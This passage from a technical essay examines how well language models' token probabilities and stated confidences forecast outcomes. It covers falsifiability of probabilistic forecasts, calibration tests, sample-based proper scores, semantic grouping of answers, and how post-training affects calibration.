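Their own framework also leaves room for the calibration result. Suppose a base model reads a quiz with the correct letter printed after each question. The person who wrote the answer key knew the answers, so the text comes from a faithful witness and not from a guesser. The log score then rewards the model for giving "B" a probability of 0.7 on questions where, as far as the model can tell, B is right seven times in ten. A question in the prompt therefore doesn't turn a forecast into a guess by itself. It depends on who wrote the training text, and on whether later training rewarded single answers. (How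 far this calibration survives reinforcement learning is a matter for experiment.)

Token probabilities are sometimes better than stated ones. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) cites an earlier finding that token probabilities were more accurate on health questions, especially in smaller models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The entropy of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones considerably better than their stated confidence does.

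*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) describes a similar case with GPT-4o and a puzzle about number pairs. The correct rule works in both directions, so if 3 leads to 8, then 8 leads to 3. Where the evidence for this rule was strong, the model's next-token distribution gave the correct number a probability of 98.7 per cent. When asked to reason step by step, the model missed the pattern and guessed. The result comes from one prompt template and few examples.

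Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, found that the probabilities implicit in text completion often diverged from the known truth. Irrelevant details, including unrelated earlier events, swayed these probabilities. Multiple-choice tests of the same models' explicit answers did not reveal these errors.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a direct comparison in *Same Answer, Different Future*, also using a coin. They gave models evidence about its bias, either as a record of tosses or as a statement such as the number of heads. In the models they could run themselves, they then compared the probability of heads as the next token with the model's estimate of how many of the next hundred tosses would be heads. An ideal observer would give the same figure both ways.

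The models' next-token probabilities and stated estimates responded differently to the same information. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, was given a record of 64 tosses, its next-token probability of heads was about 37 percentage points higher if 75 per cent of the tosses were heads than if 25 per cent were. The stated estimates of the three smallest models barely reacted to such records, and in one of them the difference was one point. Telling Llama the chance of heads outright had almost no effect on its next-token probability, but such statements did move the small models' stated estimates. Asking for the chance of heads on the next toss narrowed the gap between stated estimates and next-token probabilities but did not close it.

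This supports Wagner and Abend's claim that the two numbers differ, but it hardly supports always preferring the stated one. When the text is an accurate record of coin tosses, the small model's next-token probability is a better forecast than its stated estimate. To state a good estimate, the model has to turn the record into a number. When Qwen3-8B, another small model, wrote out a count of the heads first, its estimates followed the record almost one for one. The newest of the larger models did nearly as well without writing out a count.

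### How good stated probabilities are

Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated. Measurements from 2026 range from respectable to dreadful.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for an answer and the probability that it was correct. The questions covered spatial puzzles, calculations and the exact words of well-known books, as well as things that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The scoring used a simpler form of the Brier score, which squares only the error in the probability stated for the chosen answer. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25 per cent costs 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875 on average.

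The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

These scores depend on both how much a model knows and how well it judges its own answers, because a model that is right more often has less to be uncertain about. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7 per cent of the questions correctly, and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7 per cent every time. The volunteer answered only 70.5 per cent correctly, and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5 per cent every time. Their final scores were almost equal, so the volunteer's probabilities did much more than Gemini's to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. However, one volunteer is too small a sample to represent people in general.

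Stated probabilities did far worse on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it rated itself at least 50 per cent likely to settle, and state a probability for each. After the team removed problems that already had solutions or were badly formulated, 87 remained. The average stated probability was 61.7 per cent, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model found 9. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50 per cent every time.

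The model's method of selection explains some of this, because anyone who keeps only the problems they rate highly will tend to keep the ones they have overrated. The ranking was still useful. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it assigned a probability of at least 75 per cent, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use the probabilities to decide where to start, but not to predict how many problems would be solved.

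Smaller models tend not to give low figures. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to mathematics problems from three open models. The stated confidence was below 0.5 in fewer than 5 per cent of responses, and it was usually high even when the answer was wrong.

A model may also miscalculate the probability it states. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight models on probability exercises. Average accuracy was 96 per cent on standard exercises and 59 per cent on counterintuitive ones. Misleading suggestions in the prompt lowered average accuracy by up to 34 per cent.

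*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that the probabilities capable models state are good measures of their beliefs, but that the models don't always make the decisions that those probabilities and the decision rule in the prompt imply. For example, a model could put the chance of rain at 80 per cent and still decide not to take an umbrella, despite an instruction to take one whenever the chance exceeds 50 per cent.

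### The model or the objective

Wagner and Abend answer that bad stated probabilities come from faults in the model's knowledge or reasoning, not from the training objective, so better knowledge and reasoning would improve them. But they argue that removing the lean towards heads from token probabilities would require different training text or a different loss.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for blaming the model. It reports that models contain a well-calibrated internal signal of whether an answer is accurate, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the output to match the internal signal made the stated figures considerably more accurate.

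*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) takes the harsher view that stated confidence is only more generated text. On this view, a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. This turns Wagner and Abend's argument against them. If the token "heads" reflects how people write about coins, the tokens "90 per cent" may reflect how people write about certainty. A base model that continues "I am" with "90 per cent sure" is matching text in the way they warn about.

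Their best reply is that post-training can reward a model for stating the right probability. But that reward has to be explicit. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't reward good probabilities, so when a model trained this way states bad ones, the objective is at fault too. Defenders of token probabilities can make the same excuse. The log score would produce the right probabilities for events if the training text reported those events faithfully, so they could equally blame only the text.

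The remaining difference is practical. For most events, nobody has a body of text that faithfully records how often they happen, and nobody is likely to write one. Anyone can score a stated percentage without such a text by waiting to see whether the event happens.

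## Whether open-ended output can be shown wrong

If a model puts the chance of tea at 50 per cent and the next customer orders juice, the order doesn't refute the forecast, and an order for tea wouldn't have confirmed it. The Hacker News commenter who wanted every prediction to be falsifiable could take this as a reason not to call such figures predictions. But weather forecasts, life insurance tables and much of physics also make claims that a single outcome can't confirm or refute, and philosophers of science were worrying about this some ninety years ago.

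### Refuting a probability

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule something out. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he acknowledged that probabilities pose a problem for this view. Strictly speaking, a probability between 0 and 1 rules out nothing, since even a fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row. Popper proposed that if anyone who repeats an experiment gets the same large deviation from the stated probabilities, scientists should treat it as a refutation rather than luck, although logic doesn't force them to.

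Gillies (1971), in *A Falsifying Rule for Probability Statements*, tried to turn this decision into an explicit rule. Gillies points out that the rule can't simply reject a hypothesis whenever it gave the observed event a low probability. Any particular sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so such a rule would reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair whatever happened. Similarly, the tiny probability that a language model assigns to an ordinary paragraph is no evidence against the model.

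Under Gillies's own rule, a tester first reduces the data to a summary, such as the number of heads. The tester then rejects the hypothesis if the summary falls in a region that is improbable as a whole and in which each value is much less probable than the most probable value overall.

If the forecast of 0.7 for tea is correct, 100 orders at the café will include 70 teas on average. Suppose a tester rejects the forecast when a sample of 100 orders includes 60 teas or fewer. If 0.7 is right, the total probability of such counts is about 2 per cent, and each is at most a tenth as probable as a count of exactly 70. At the real café, half the orders are for tea, so the count is 60 or fewer in about 98 per cent of such samples, and the tester nearly always catches the model's error. The cut-off of 60 is a convention, and a more cautious tester would pick a lower number.

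### How evidence accumulates

We can also measure the evidence without a cut-off, by comparing two forecasters one order at a time. The true frequencies give tea a probability of 0.5 and the model gives it 0.7, so each order for tea multiplies the odds in favour of the true frequencies by 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. Each coffee multiplies them by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and each juice by 0.2/0.1 = 2. An order for tea is therefore weak evidence for the wrong forecaster. After 50 teas, 30 coffees and 20 juices, the odds are

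$$\left(\tfrac{0.5}{0.7}\right)^{50} \times 1.5^{30} \times 2^{20} \approx 10{,}000.$$

The logarithm of this number is 100 times the divergence of 0.092 nats between the two forecasts. In about two thirds of samples of 100 orders, the odds fall between roughly 120 to 1 and 800,000 to 1, and about one sample in fifty favours the model.

A sceptic could also test the model by betting against it. She starts with £1 and bets all her money on every order, at odds set by the model's probabilities, dividing each stake among the drinks in their true proportions. Each order multiplies her money by the same factors as before, so after 100 orders she typically has about £10,000. If the model's probabilities were right, her chance of reaching that sum would be at most one in 10,000, however long she played. Reaching it would therefore refute the model in Popper's practical sense.

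But her method needs a rival forecast to bet with. She couldn't have known from the model's average loss of 1.122 nats that anything was wrong unless she knew that 1.030 was achievable.

### Passing a test without knowing anything

A tester can check calibration without a rival forecaster, by collecting the occasions on which a forecaster gave an event a 70 per cent chance and counting how often the event followed. But a calibrated forecast can be almost useless. For example, a language model that ignored its context and always gave each token its overall share of all text would be perfectly calibrated.

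Foster and Hart (2023) describe a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100 per cent before each wet day and 0 per cent before each dry one. Another always says 50 per cent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the squared error in the probability of rain averages 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second. A third who said 90 per cent before wet days and 10 per cent before dry ones would be miscalibrated, but would have an average squared error of only 0.01.

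The forecaster who always says 50 per cent knows how often it rains. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) shows that even without this knowledge, she can guarantee calibration in the long run on any sequence of wet and dry days, as long as she may pick her forecasts partly at random.

A later, simpler version of the method is easier to understand. The forecaster keeps a tally for each figure she might announce, such as 0 per cent, 10 per cent, 20 per cent and so on. The tally for 30 per cent shows whether it has rained more or less often than that on the days when she said "30 per cent". Rain cannot fall on fewer than 0 per cent of days or on more than 100 per cent, so there must be two neighbouring figures where the lower has been too low or exactly right, and the higher has been too high or exactly right.

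Suppose the two figures are 30 and 40 per cent. The forecaster announces one of them at random, favouring the one whose tally has the smaller error. Rain makes the tally for 30 worse if she announced 30, and improves the tally for 40 if she announced 40. A dry day does the reverse. If she chooses with the right probabilities, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel whether or not it rains, so the errors grow much more slowly than the number of days.

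Because the method is random, its guarantee holds against an opponent who controls the event but must act without seeing the forecast. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) considers an opponent who sees each forecast first. He can make the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent and prevent it otherwise, so every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

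Adding more checks doesn't help as much as one would expect. A tester might look separately at odd and even days, or only at days that follow two dry ones. In their 2011 review, *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra describe a result, co-authored by Sandroni and Smorodinsky, that an ignorant forecaster can pass, in the long run, every check of this kind that a computer program could carry out. Sandroni then extended the result to all tests with two reasonable properties. The test must pass or fail the forecaster after a finite number of days, and someone who knew the true probabilities must be very likely to pass it. A forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the weather can pass any such test with the same high probability.

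The review also covers ways around this result, several of which suit language models. One is to compare forecasters. Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed that a test much like the odds calculation above can identify the informed expert in a pair, provided one of them is informed. If neither is, the test will still select one, even though both may be wrong.

Another way round is to exploit the limits of computation, since passing a test in ignorance can take an enormous amount of calculation. Fortnow and Vohra devised a simple test in which the outcomes spell out a number followed by its factors. Forecasters fail if they didn't give a high probability to the correct factors when they appeared. An ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, and nobody has a fast method for that. Yudkowsky's list of products and primes is very similar, so it could also serve as a test that a forecaster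 without the relevant ability cannot fake.

Olszewski and Sandroni found a test that an ignorant forecaster will eventually fail, though it may take a very long time. The test uses the forecasts she would have made if events had gone differently. When they barred such forecasts from the test, the ignorant forecaster could pass again. It is awkward to ask a weather forecaster for these forecasts, but an engineer can easily get them from a language model by running it on any context, including ones nobody has written.

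Nobody supposes that pre-training produces this kind of forecaster, since the log score penalises uninformative forecasts. The theorem matters because people often present a good calibration chart as proof that a model's probabilities are right, when a forecaster that knows nothing about the outcomes can produce one too.

### What the forecast is about

At the café, the true frequencies exist independently of the model, and anyone can count them. It is harder to say what the true next-token distribution is for ordinary prose. Aboulalaâ defines the true probability of a passage as its relative frequency among all passages of the same length in the language. Writing $N(c)$ for the number of times a context $c$ occurs, this makes the true probability of a next token $w$ roughly

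$$P^\star(w \mid c) = \frac{N(cw)}{N(c)}.$$

This works well for "The customer ordered" but badly for long contexts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different sequences of 20 tokens, so nearly every long context that occurs does so only once. For such a context, the formula gives a probability of 1 to the token that followed and 0 to every other token. For a context that nobody has written yet, it gives zero divided by zero. The perfect forecaster under this definition would be a complete archive of everything ever written, which could not be used to predict a new sentence.

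Aboulalaâ avoids this outcome by distinguishing three distributions: the true one, the one counted from the training corpus, and the one the model computes. He treats the corpus as a sample from the true distribution, and points out that the counted distribution is useless for generating text because it gives every new passage a probability of zero. The model does better by treating similar contexts alike, using what follows one to forecast what follows the others.

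If the corpus is a sample, the true distribution must include what people might have written as well as what they have written. This is a sensible idealisation that statisticians routinely make, but we can never find the true probabilities for even one long context by counting.

Weather forecasts face the same difficulty. The atmosphere over Leeds is never in exactly the same state on two mornings, so nobody can count how often rain follows a particular state. Meteorologists still compare forecasters over many different mornings, and the odds calculation works the same way for text, multiplying one ratio per token without requiring any context to repeat. One model can therefore be a better forecaster than another over a million unique contexts, even if none of those contexts has a correct probability.

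### Asking many people for the next word

Another way to get a distribution for a long context is to show it to many people and have each of them continue it. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, used 55 short English passages from news, fiction and science. About 40 people had suggested the next word at each of 2,687 points. Ilia and Aziz sampled next words from three language models at the same points and compared them with the people's suggestions.

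Their measure, total variation distance, adds up the differences between two distributions and halves the total. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no words in common. The café model is 0.2 away from the true frequencies. Two groups of people will also differ by chance, so Ilia and Aziz split the human answers in half and measured the distance between the halves.

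| Compared with people's next words | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Other people | 0.42 |
| BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT, asked 40 separate times | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT, asked once for a list of 40 words | 0.82 |

Bringing GPT-2 to the human level required replacing about 60 per cent of its distributions with human ones. The model did worst where the context allowed many possible next words, and much better where grammar narrowed the choice. Training it on some of the passages themselves did not improve it.

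The usual measure of calibration did not show how far GPT-2 was from people's answers. It compares the probability of a model's top word with how often that word is the one in the original passage. GPT-2 was well calibrated by this measure, with an error of only 0.02, whereas groups of people had errors of 0.11 to 0.14.

However, people who suggest a plausible next word may name the first common word that comes to mind, where the author chose a more particular one. Even a perfect forecaster of published prose might therefore differ from the 40 volunteers. ChatGPT had a further disadvantage if, as Wagner and Abend argue, a request for a word calls for a single best answer.

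Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, showed that training can bring models closer to the range of answers people give. They trained two models on all of the volunteers' answers for some passages and tested them on others. The distance for Mistral-7B, an open assistant model, fell from 0.812 to 0.499, close to the 0.443 between groups of people. GPT-2 improved less, from 0.607 to 0.550. Training on the original passages left both almost unchanged. For Mistral, training on only the most popular answer at each point reduced the distance to 0.563, so much of the gain came from learning what sort of word people usually give, and the rest from learning how their answers vary. The trained Mistral also did worse on factual questions with one right answer.

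These models are old or small, so the distances may not hold for current ones. But the experiments provide a standard by which a next-token distribution can be wrong, even in a context that occurs only once in print.

### Scoring a generator from its samples

The commenter's more serious point was that novel text has no existing original to compare it with. A single novel text is indeed poorly suited to scoring, but a generator of novel texts can receive a proper score even if nobody can see its probabilities.

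Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, needed such a score because their models don't output token probabilities. At each step the model produces a list of numbers, which a separate network decodes into several tokens at once. Researchers can draw as many samples as they like from the model but cannot look up any sample's probability.

The solution starts from the Brier score. Subtracting the Brier cost from 1 gives a version in which higher is better. If the model assigns probability $P(y)$ to what really happened, this score is

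$$2P(y) - \sum_x P(x)^2.$$

We can estimate both parts from samples. The chance that one sample matches the real outcome is $P(y)$, and the chance that two independent samples match each other is $\sum_x P(x)^2$. To estimate the score, we draw two samples, count how many match the real outcome, and subtract 1 if the samples match each other. A single trial gives only −1, 0 or 1, but the estimate is unbiased, and its average over many trials approaches the Brier score.

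The café shows why the subtraction matters.

| Generator | Average matches with the real order | Chance that the samples match each other | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True frequencies | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| The model | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Always tea | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Counting matches alone would favour the generator that always writes "tea". Subtracting the matches between samples penalises that generator for its lack of variety, so a generator that uses the true frequencies scores best.

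Shao and colleagues apply this to runs of one to four tokens that continue a real text, and combine the four results into a score called BrierLM. During the training of ordinary language models, BrierLM tracked the usual log loss almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of −0.991. The correlation is negative because a good BrierLM score is high and a good loss is low.

They stop at four tokens, and the method would be impractical for whole texts. With a perplexity of 12.5 per token, a 20-token sample matches the real continuation about once in 10²² attempts, so the estimate, though still unbiased, would in practice always be zero.

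One remedy is to measure how close the samples come to the real outcome instead of requiring an exact match. Shao and colleagues do this in training, where the outputs are lists of numbers, so the distance between them can be calculated. Their loss is twice the average distance between the samples and the real outcome, minus the average distance between pairs of samples. This loss is also strictly proper. Using it on whole texts would require a measure of distance that reflects what readers care about, and a bad measure would reward the wrong texts.

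### Grouping answers by meaning

For many questions, a simpler remedy is to group answers by meaning, because different wordings can give the same answer. Suppose a model is asked ten times for Australia's capital. It writes "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" three times, "The capital is Canberra" once and "Sydney" twice. Treated as separate strings, these answers have an entropy of 1.28 nats, and the model looks very unsure. Grouped by meaning, eight answers are Canberra and two are Sydney, and the entropy is only 0.50 nats, so most of the apparent doubt was about phrasing. Kuhn and colleagues (2023), whom Ilia and Aziz cite, introduced this second quantity and called it semantic entropy.

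To group longer answers, engineers usually use a second model to check whether two answers imply each other. The implication must hold in both directions, since "She was born in 1952" implies "She was born in the 1950s" but not the reverse. The two-sample method can then count any two answers, whether samples or the reference, as matching if they fall in the same group. The result is a proper score for the model's probabilities over meanings.

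The method treats every difference within a group as harmless. If a café owner only distinguishes hot drinks from cold ones, the model's forecast is 0.9 for hot, against a true frequency of 0.8. A model that gave tea 0.1, coffee 0.7 and juice 0.2 would get a perfect score, because its hot drinks total 0.8, even though its probabilities for tea and coffee are badly wrong. Coarser groups make matches more common and hide more errors. The judge can also make mistakes, and its pairwise judgements can be inconsistent, for instance if it accepts one answer as equivalent to two others but judges those two to be different from each other.

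Ilia and Aziz tried a crude form of grouping: they clustered single words with similar meanings and compared the clusters. The models still fell short of people by about as much, so synonyms alone did not explain the mismatch.

### Checking one claim at a time

Two long answers rarely have the same overall meaning, but a long answer may contain many claims that a reader can check separately. The sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney, on the Pacific coast" makes a false claim about the capital and a true one about Sydney's location, so an evaluator would report that half its claims are correct.

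Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, makes a related point about systems that generate molecular structures and weather forecasts. Some researchers define a hallucination as an output to which the model gives a low probability, and they filter such outputs out. That works on artificial data whose rules the researchers wrote themselves. Rathkopf objects that in science, an output unlike anything in the training data may be an error or a discovery. For a predicted molecular structure, the only way to find out is to check it against the real molecule. The structure can therefore be entirely new and still be right or wrong, which answers the complaint that novel output has nothing to be scored against.

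However, the share of correct claims is easy to inflate. Adding eight obvious truths about Australia to the two claims above would raise it from 50 to 90 per cent without correcting the false one. Failing to find a source for a claim also does not show that the claim is false. And an answer can mislead by omission even if every claim in it is true.

We also can't judge the model's probabilities from the share alone. To do that, we need the model to state a probability for each claim, or an evaluator to sample many answers and count how often the claim appears. The count can be misleading, because a model trained to give its best guess may repeat a doubtful claim in every answer.

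Token probabilities are no substitute, because they divide a fixed total among competing continuations. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small model completing "A computer is not an". The word "airplane" makes the sentence plainly true, but the model gave it a probability of only 0.0055 because dozens of other words would fit as well. After "A computer is an", the probability of "airplane" fell to about 0.00003. Both probabilities are small, and comparing them distinguishes the true statement from the false one.

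Richardson and colleagues test predictions in sets. A model that treats "alcohol" as a good ending for "When driving, it is not safe to drink" should not also favour it when the word "not" is removed. If the model favours "alcohol" in both sentences, the tester can tell that something is wrong without checking any outcome in the world. Base models did poorly on these tests, and on some of them larger models did worse than smaller ones. Passing would be weak evidence that a model's predictions are true, since a model can be consistently mistaken.

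### Poems and plans

A poem may contain no claims, or only claims that nobody is meant to check. It can still fail a definite request, for example if it has 13 lines when the user asked for a sonnet, or is in French when the user asked for Welsh. Readers can also dislike it or give it a low mark, but that doesn't refute it. We can still score the model's probability distribution on how well it forecasts existing poems. That score would be evidence of how well the model captures the way people write poetry, but even a model that scored well could write a dull poem.

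A plan is harder to classify because it mixes several kinds of sentence. "The ferry leaves at nine" is a claim that anyone can check against the timetable. "Take the ferry" is advice, which is neither true nor false. "If you take the ferry, you will arrive by noon" is a conditional forecast, which the traveller can test only by taking the ferry. If she arrives at half past eleven, she will know that the plan worked but not whether it was the best one, because she cannot make the same journey on the same morning by another route.

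## Whether token probabilities match outcomes, before and after reinforcement learning

Trivia answers can be easier to mark than plans because a trivia question usually has one right answer. We can also ask a model the same question 50 times. If 35 of the answers name Canberra, the model in effect gives Canberra a probability of 0.7. Over thousands of questions, we can check whether the answers it gives 70 per cent of the time are right about 70 per cent of the time.

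Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran this check on more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style. Base models passed remarkably often, although pre-training never scores them on it directly. Post-trained models often failed.

### Fifty answers to each question

The Apple team tested Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The four sets of questions were school arithmetic problems, mathematics problems mostly at competition level, general trivia, and factual questions that their compilers had selected to be hard for older GPT models. Each prompt began with five example questions and answers. All five answers were bare words or numbers, complete sentences, or (for mathematics only) step-by-step reasoning.

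For each question, they sampled 50 answers without changing the model's probabilities and grouped them by meaning. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as correct if that group matched the reference answer. Their calibration error is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so a model that is always 10 percentage points too confident scores about 0.1.

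Base models that gave bare answers or full sentences were well calibrated on nearly every test. Even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. A model with little knowledge gave many different answers, so its confidence in any one was suitably low.

The results for Qwen3-8B on the competition-level mathematics show how much the other conditions can differ.

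| Answer style | Base model's error | Post-trained model's error |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 0.017 | 0.947 |
| Full sentence | 0.031 | 0.507 |
| Written reasoning | 0.203 | 0.126 |

An overconfident model can have an error of 0.947 only if it is almost certain of its answers and almost always wrong. The post-trained model gave nearly the same wrong number 50 times, while the base model's wrong numbers varied. This is an extreme case, since few people could solve such problems without writing out any steps. Some models also reasoned when they were supposed to give only an answer, so the team discarded responses that were too long, which may have left an unusual set of answers.

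In the last row, the post-trained model has the smaller error, so post-training doesn't worsen calibration in every condition, even for one model on one set of questions.

### Why training should remove the error

The log score rewards a base model for good probabilities on tokens, not on whole answers, so it isn't obvious why the model's answers should be calibrated. For example, an answer that begins with "The" could go on to name Canberra or Sydney. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a three-step explanation and have fully proved one of the steps.

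The proved step links calibration to the loss. Take all the questions on which a base model's largest group has a share of 0.7, and suppose that this group is right only 60 per cent of the time. We could adjust the model by multiplying the probability of every answer in the largest group by a factor $s$, then rescaling so that the probabilities again add up to 1. If the model's confidence is $c$ and its accuracy is $a$, its average log loss on the correct answers changes by

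$$\ln(1 - c + cs) - a \ln s.$$

At $s = 1$, which leaves the model unchanged, the slope of this expression is $c - a$, or 0.1 in the example, so making $s$ slightly smaller lowers the loss. The best value is about 0.64, which reduces the model's confidence to 60 per cent and the loss by 0.023 nats per question. If confidence equals accuracy, the slope is zero and no other value of $s$ lowers the loss.

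The theorem holds for any way of grouping answers. A model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment, with a factor that depends only on the model's confidence, can lower its loss. A more general version shows that if these adjustments can lower a model's loss only slightly, the model must be close to calibrated.

This form of calibration covers only the largest group. If we adjust the café model in this way, its probabilities for tea, coffee and juice go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. The probability for tea is now right, and the model's divergence from the true frequencies falls from 0.092 nats to 0.005, but its probability is still too high for coffee and too low for juice.

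The next step is to assume that pre-training has already made any simple adjustment that would lower the loss. There is a partial proof of this for neural networks in general. The assumption also fits how engineers train language models, since they watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it starts to rise. By contrast, engineers who train image classifiers often care only about the share of correct labels and continue past that point, and some of those classifiers are badly overconfident.

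The remaining step concerns which adjustments are easy. A language model can change the probability of a whole answer only by changing the probabilities of its tokens, beginning with the first. Let $g$ be the chance that the answer will end up in the largest group if the model writes a given token next. To carry out the adjustment, the model must multiply that token's probability by

$$1 + (s - 1)\,g$$

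and then rescale. Suppose Canberra is the largest group, with a share of 0.7, and $s$ is 0.64. The token "Canberra" always leads to that group, so its factor is 0.64. The factor for "Sydney" is 1. If "The" leads to Canberra 70 per cent of the time, its factor is about 0.75. So before writing anything, the model needs a good estimate of which answer it is going to give. It doesn't need to know whether that answer is correct.

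Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the model could make these changes, given the values of $g$. They have not proved that training would find this addition, so this step is still partly conjecture.

They also tested the idea directly by training small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a question, the spread of the model's own answers. Across the three answer styles, models whose answers were easy to predict were also well calibrated. Models were neither easy to predict nor well calibrated when they reasoned in writing, and the same was true of the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. The test is persuasive because the add-on's success indicates whether the model's confidence will match its accuracy, even though the add-on is trained without the correct answers.

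### What reasoning and rewards change

A model that works through a problem in writing usually cannot tell beforehand what answer it will reach. This makes the working useful, but it also means the explanation no longer applies. The base models that reasoned in writing were underconfident on mathematics. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right number and the other 20 make different mistakes, the model's confidence is only 60 per cent, but its most common answer is right. On school arithmetic, the most common answer was right nearly every time.

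The 60 per cent is still the chance that a randomly picked attempt is right. So whether the model is underconfident depends on whether we mean a single attempt or the most common answer.

Reinforcement learning violates a different assumption of the explanation. The link between calibration and loss requires a proper score, and a reward for correct answers is not one. A model may still be calibrated after such training, but the theory no longer provides a reason to expect it.

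A comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models helps separate the effect of the reward from the effect of learning to act as an assistant. The first was a base model, the second had also been trained on example responses, and the third had then been trained with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the responses that people or other graders preferred. The third was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This is what one would expect if the log score matters, because base training and training on example responses both use it. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests that learning to answer questions does not by itself cause the miscalibration.

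### GPT-4 and later models

The best-known result of this kind is a pair of charts in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). For a subset of MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, they compare the probability the model gave each letter, A to D, with how often that letter was correct. The points lie close to the line of perfect calibration before post-training but not after, and OpenAI acknowledged that post-training had hurt calibration significantly. Average accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions barely changed, from 73.7 per cent for the base model to 74.0 per cent for the post-trained model.

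Another early test showed that calibration varies a great deal between model generations. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), when GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

More recent work mostly finds the same loss of calibration after post-training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) followed Qwen3-8B through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers. The model's average confidence on problems from a 2024 competition rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, which made confidence less useful for judging which answers to trust. The model became more accurate, but its calibration got worse.

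*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models from three families on three reasoning benchmarks. Tuning made the models more confident without a matching gain in accuracy. Changes in the variety of their wording showed no consistent relation to the changes in confidence, so having fewer ways of phrasing things does not seem to explain the increase. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), larger instruction-tuned models often had token-based confidence close to 1.

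Tuning sometimes improves calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well models sort requests by what the user wants. Of the eight tuned models, three were better calibrated than their base versions and five were worse. Qwen2.5-7B's calibration error fell from 0.173 to 0.066 after tuning. The paper's confidence measure is approximate, and its prompts contained instructions but no examples. Base models rarely continue documents like that, which may explain some of their poor results. If so, a base model's good calibration depends on a prompt that resembles its training text.

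### Calibrated and false

A well-calibrated model can still often assert falsehoods. *Why language models hallucinate* describes a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and told to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Suppose a base model has read nothing about a person's birthday. It does best under the log score by giving each date a probability of about 1/365, which is perfectly calibrated. But the software then samples one date, and the resulting sentence sounds as certain as one giving Einstein's birthday. A user who saw 50 answers could tell from the spread of dates that each had a low probability, but users normally see only one answer.

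*Why language models hallucinate* and the earlier *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* use this to derive a lower bound on how often a model errs. Both rely on a statistical result from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If 20 per cent of the birthday statements in a sample of text are about people whose birthdays appear there only once, then about 20 per cent of the birthday statements in new text from the same source will be about people whose birthdays are not in the sample. A model trained on the sample to imitate the source must write about such people equally often and can only guess their birthdays, so it should get at least about 20 per cent of its birthday statements wrong.

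The newer paper gives a more general bound by comparing writing with judging. Imagine a mixture in which half the statements are true ones from the training source and half are random errors, and suppose we sort them by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If $m$ is the share we sort wrongly, then

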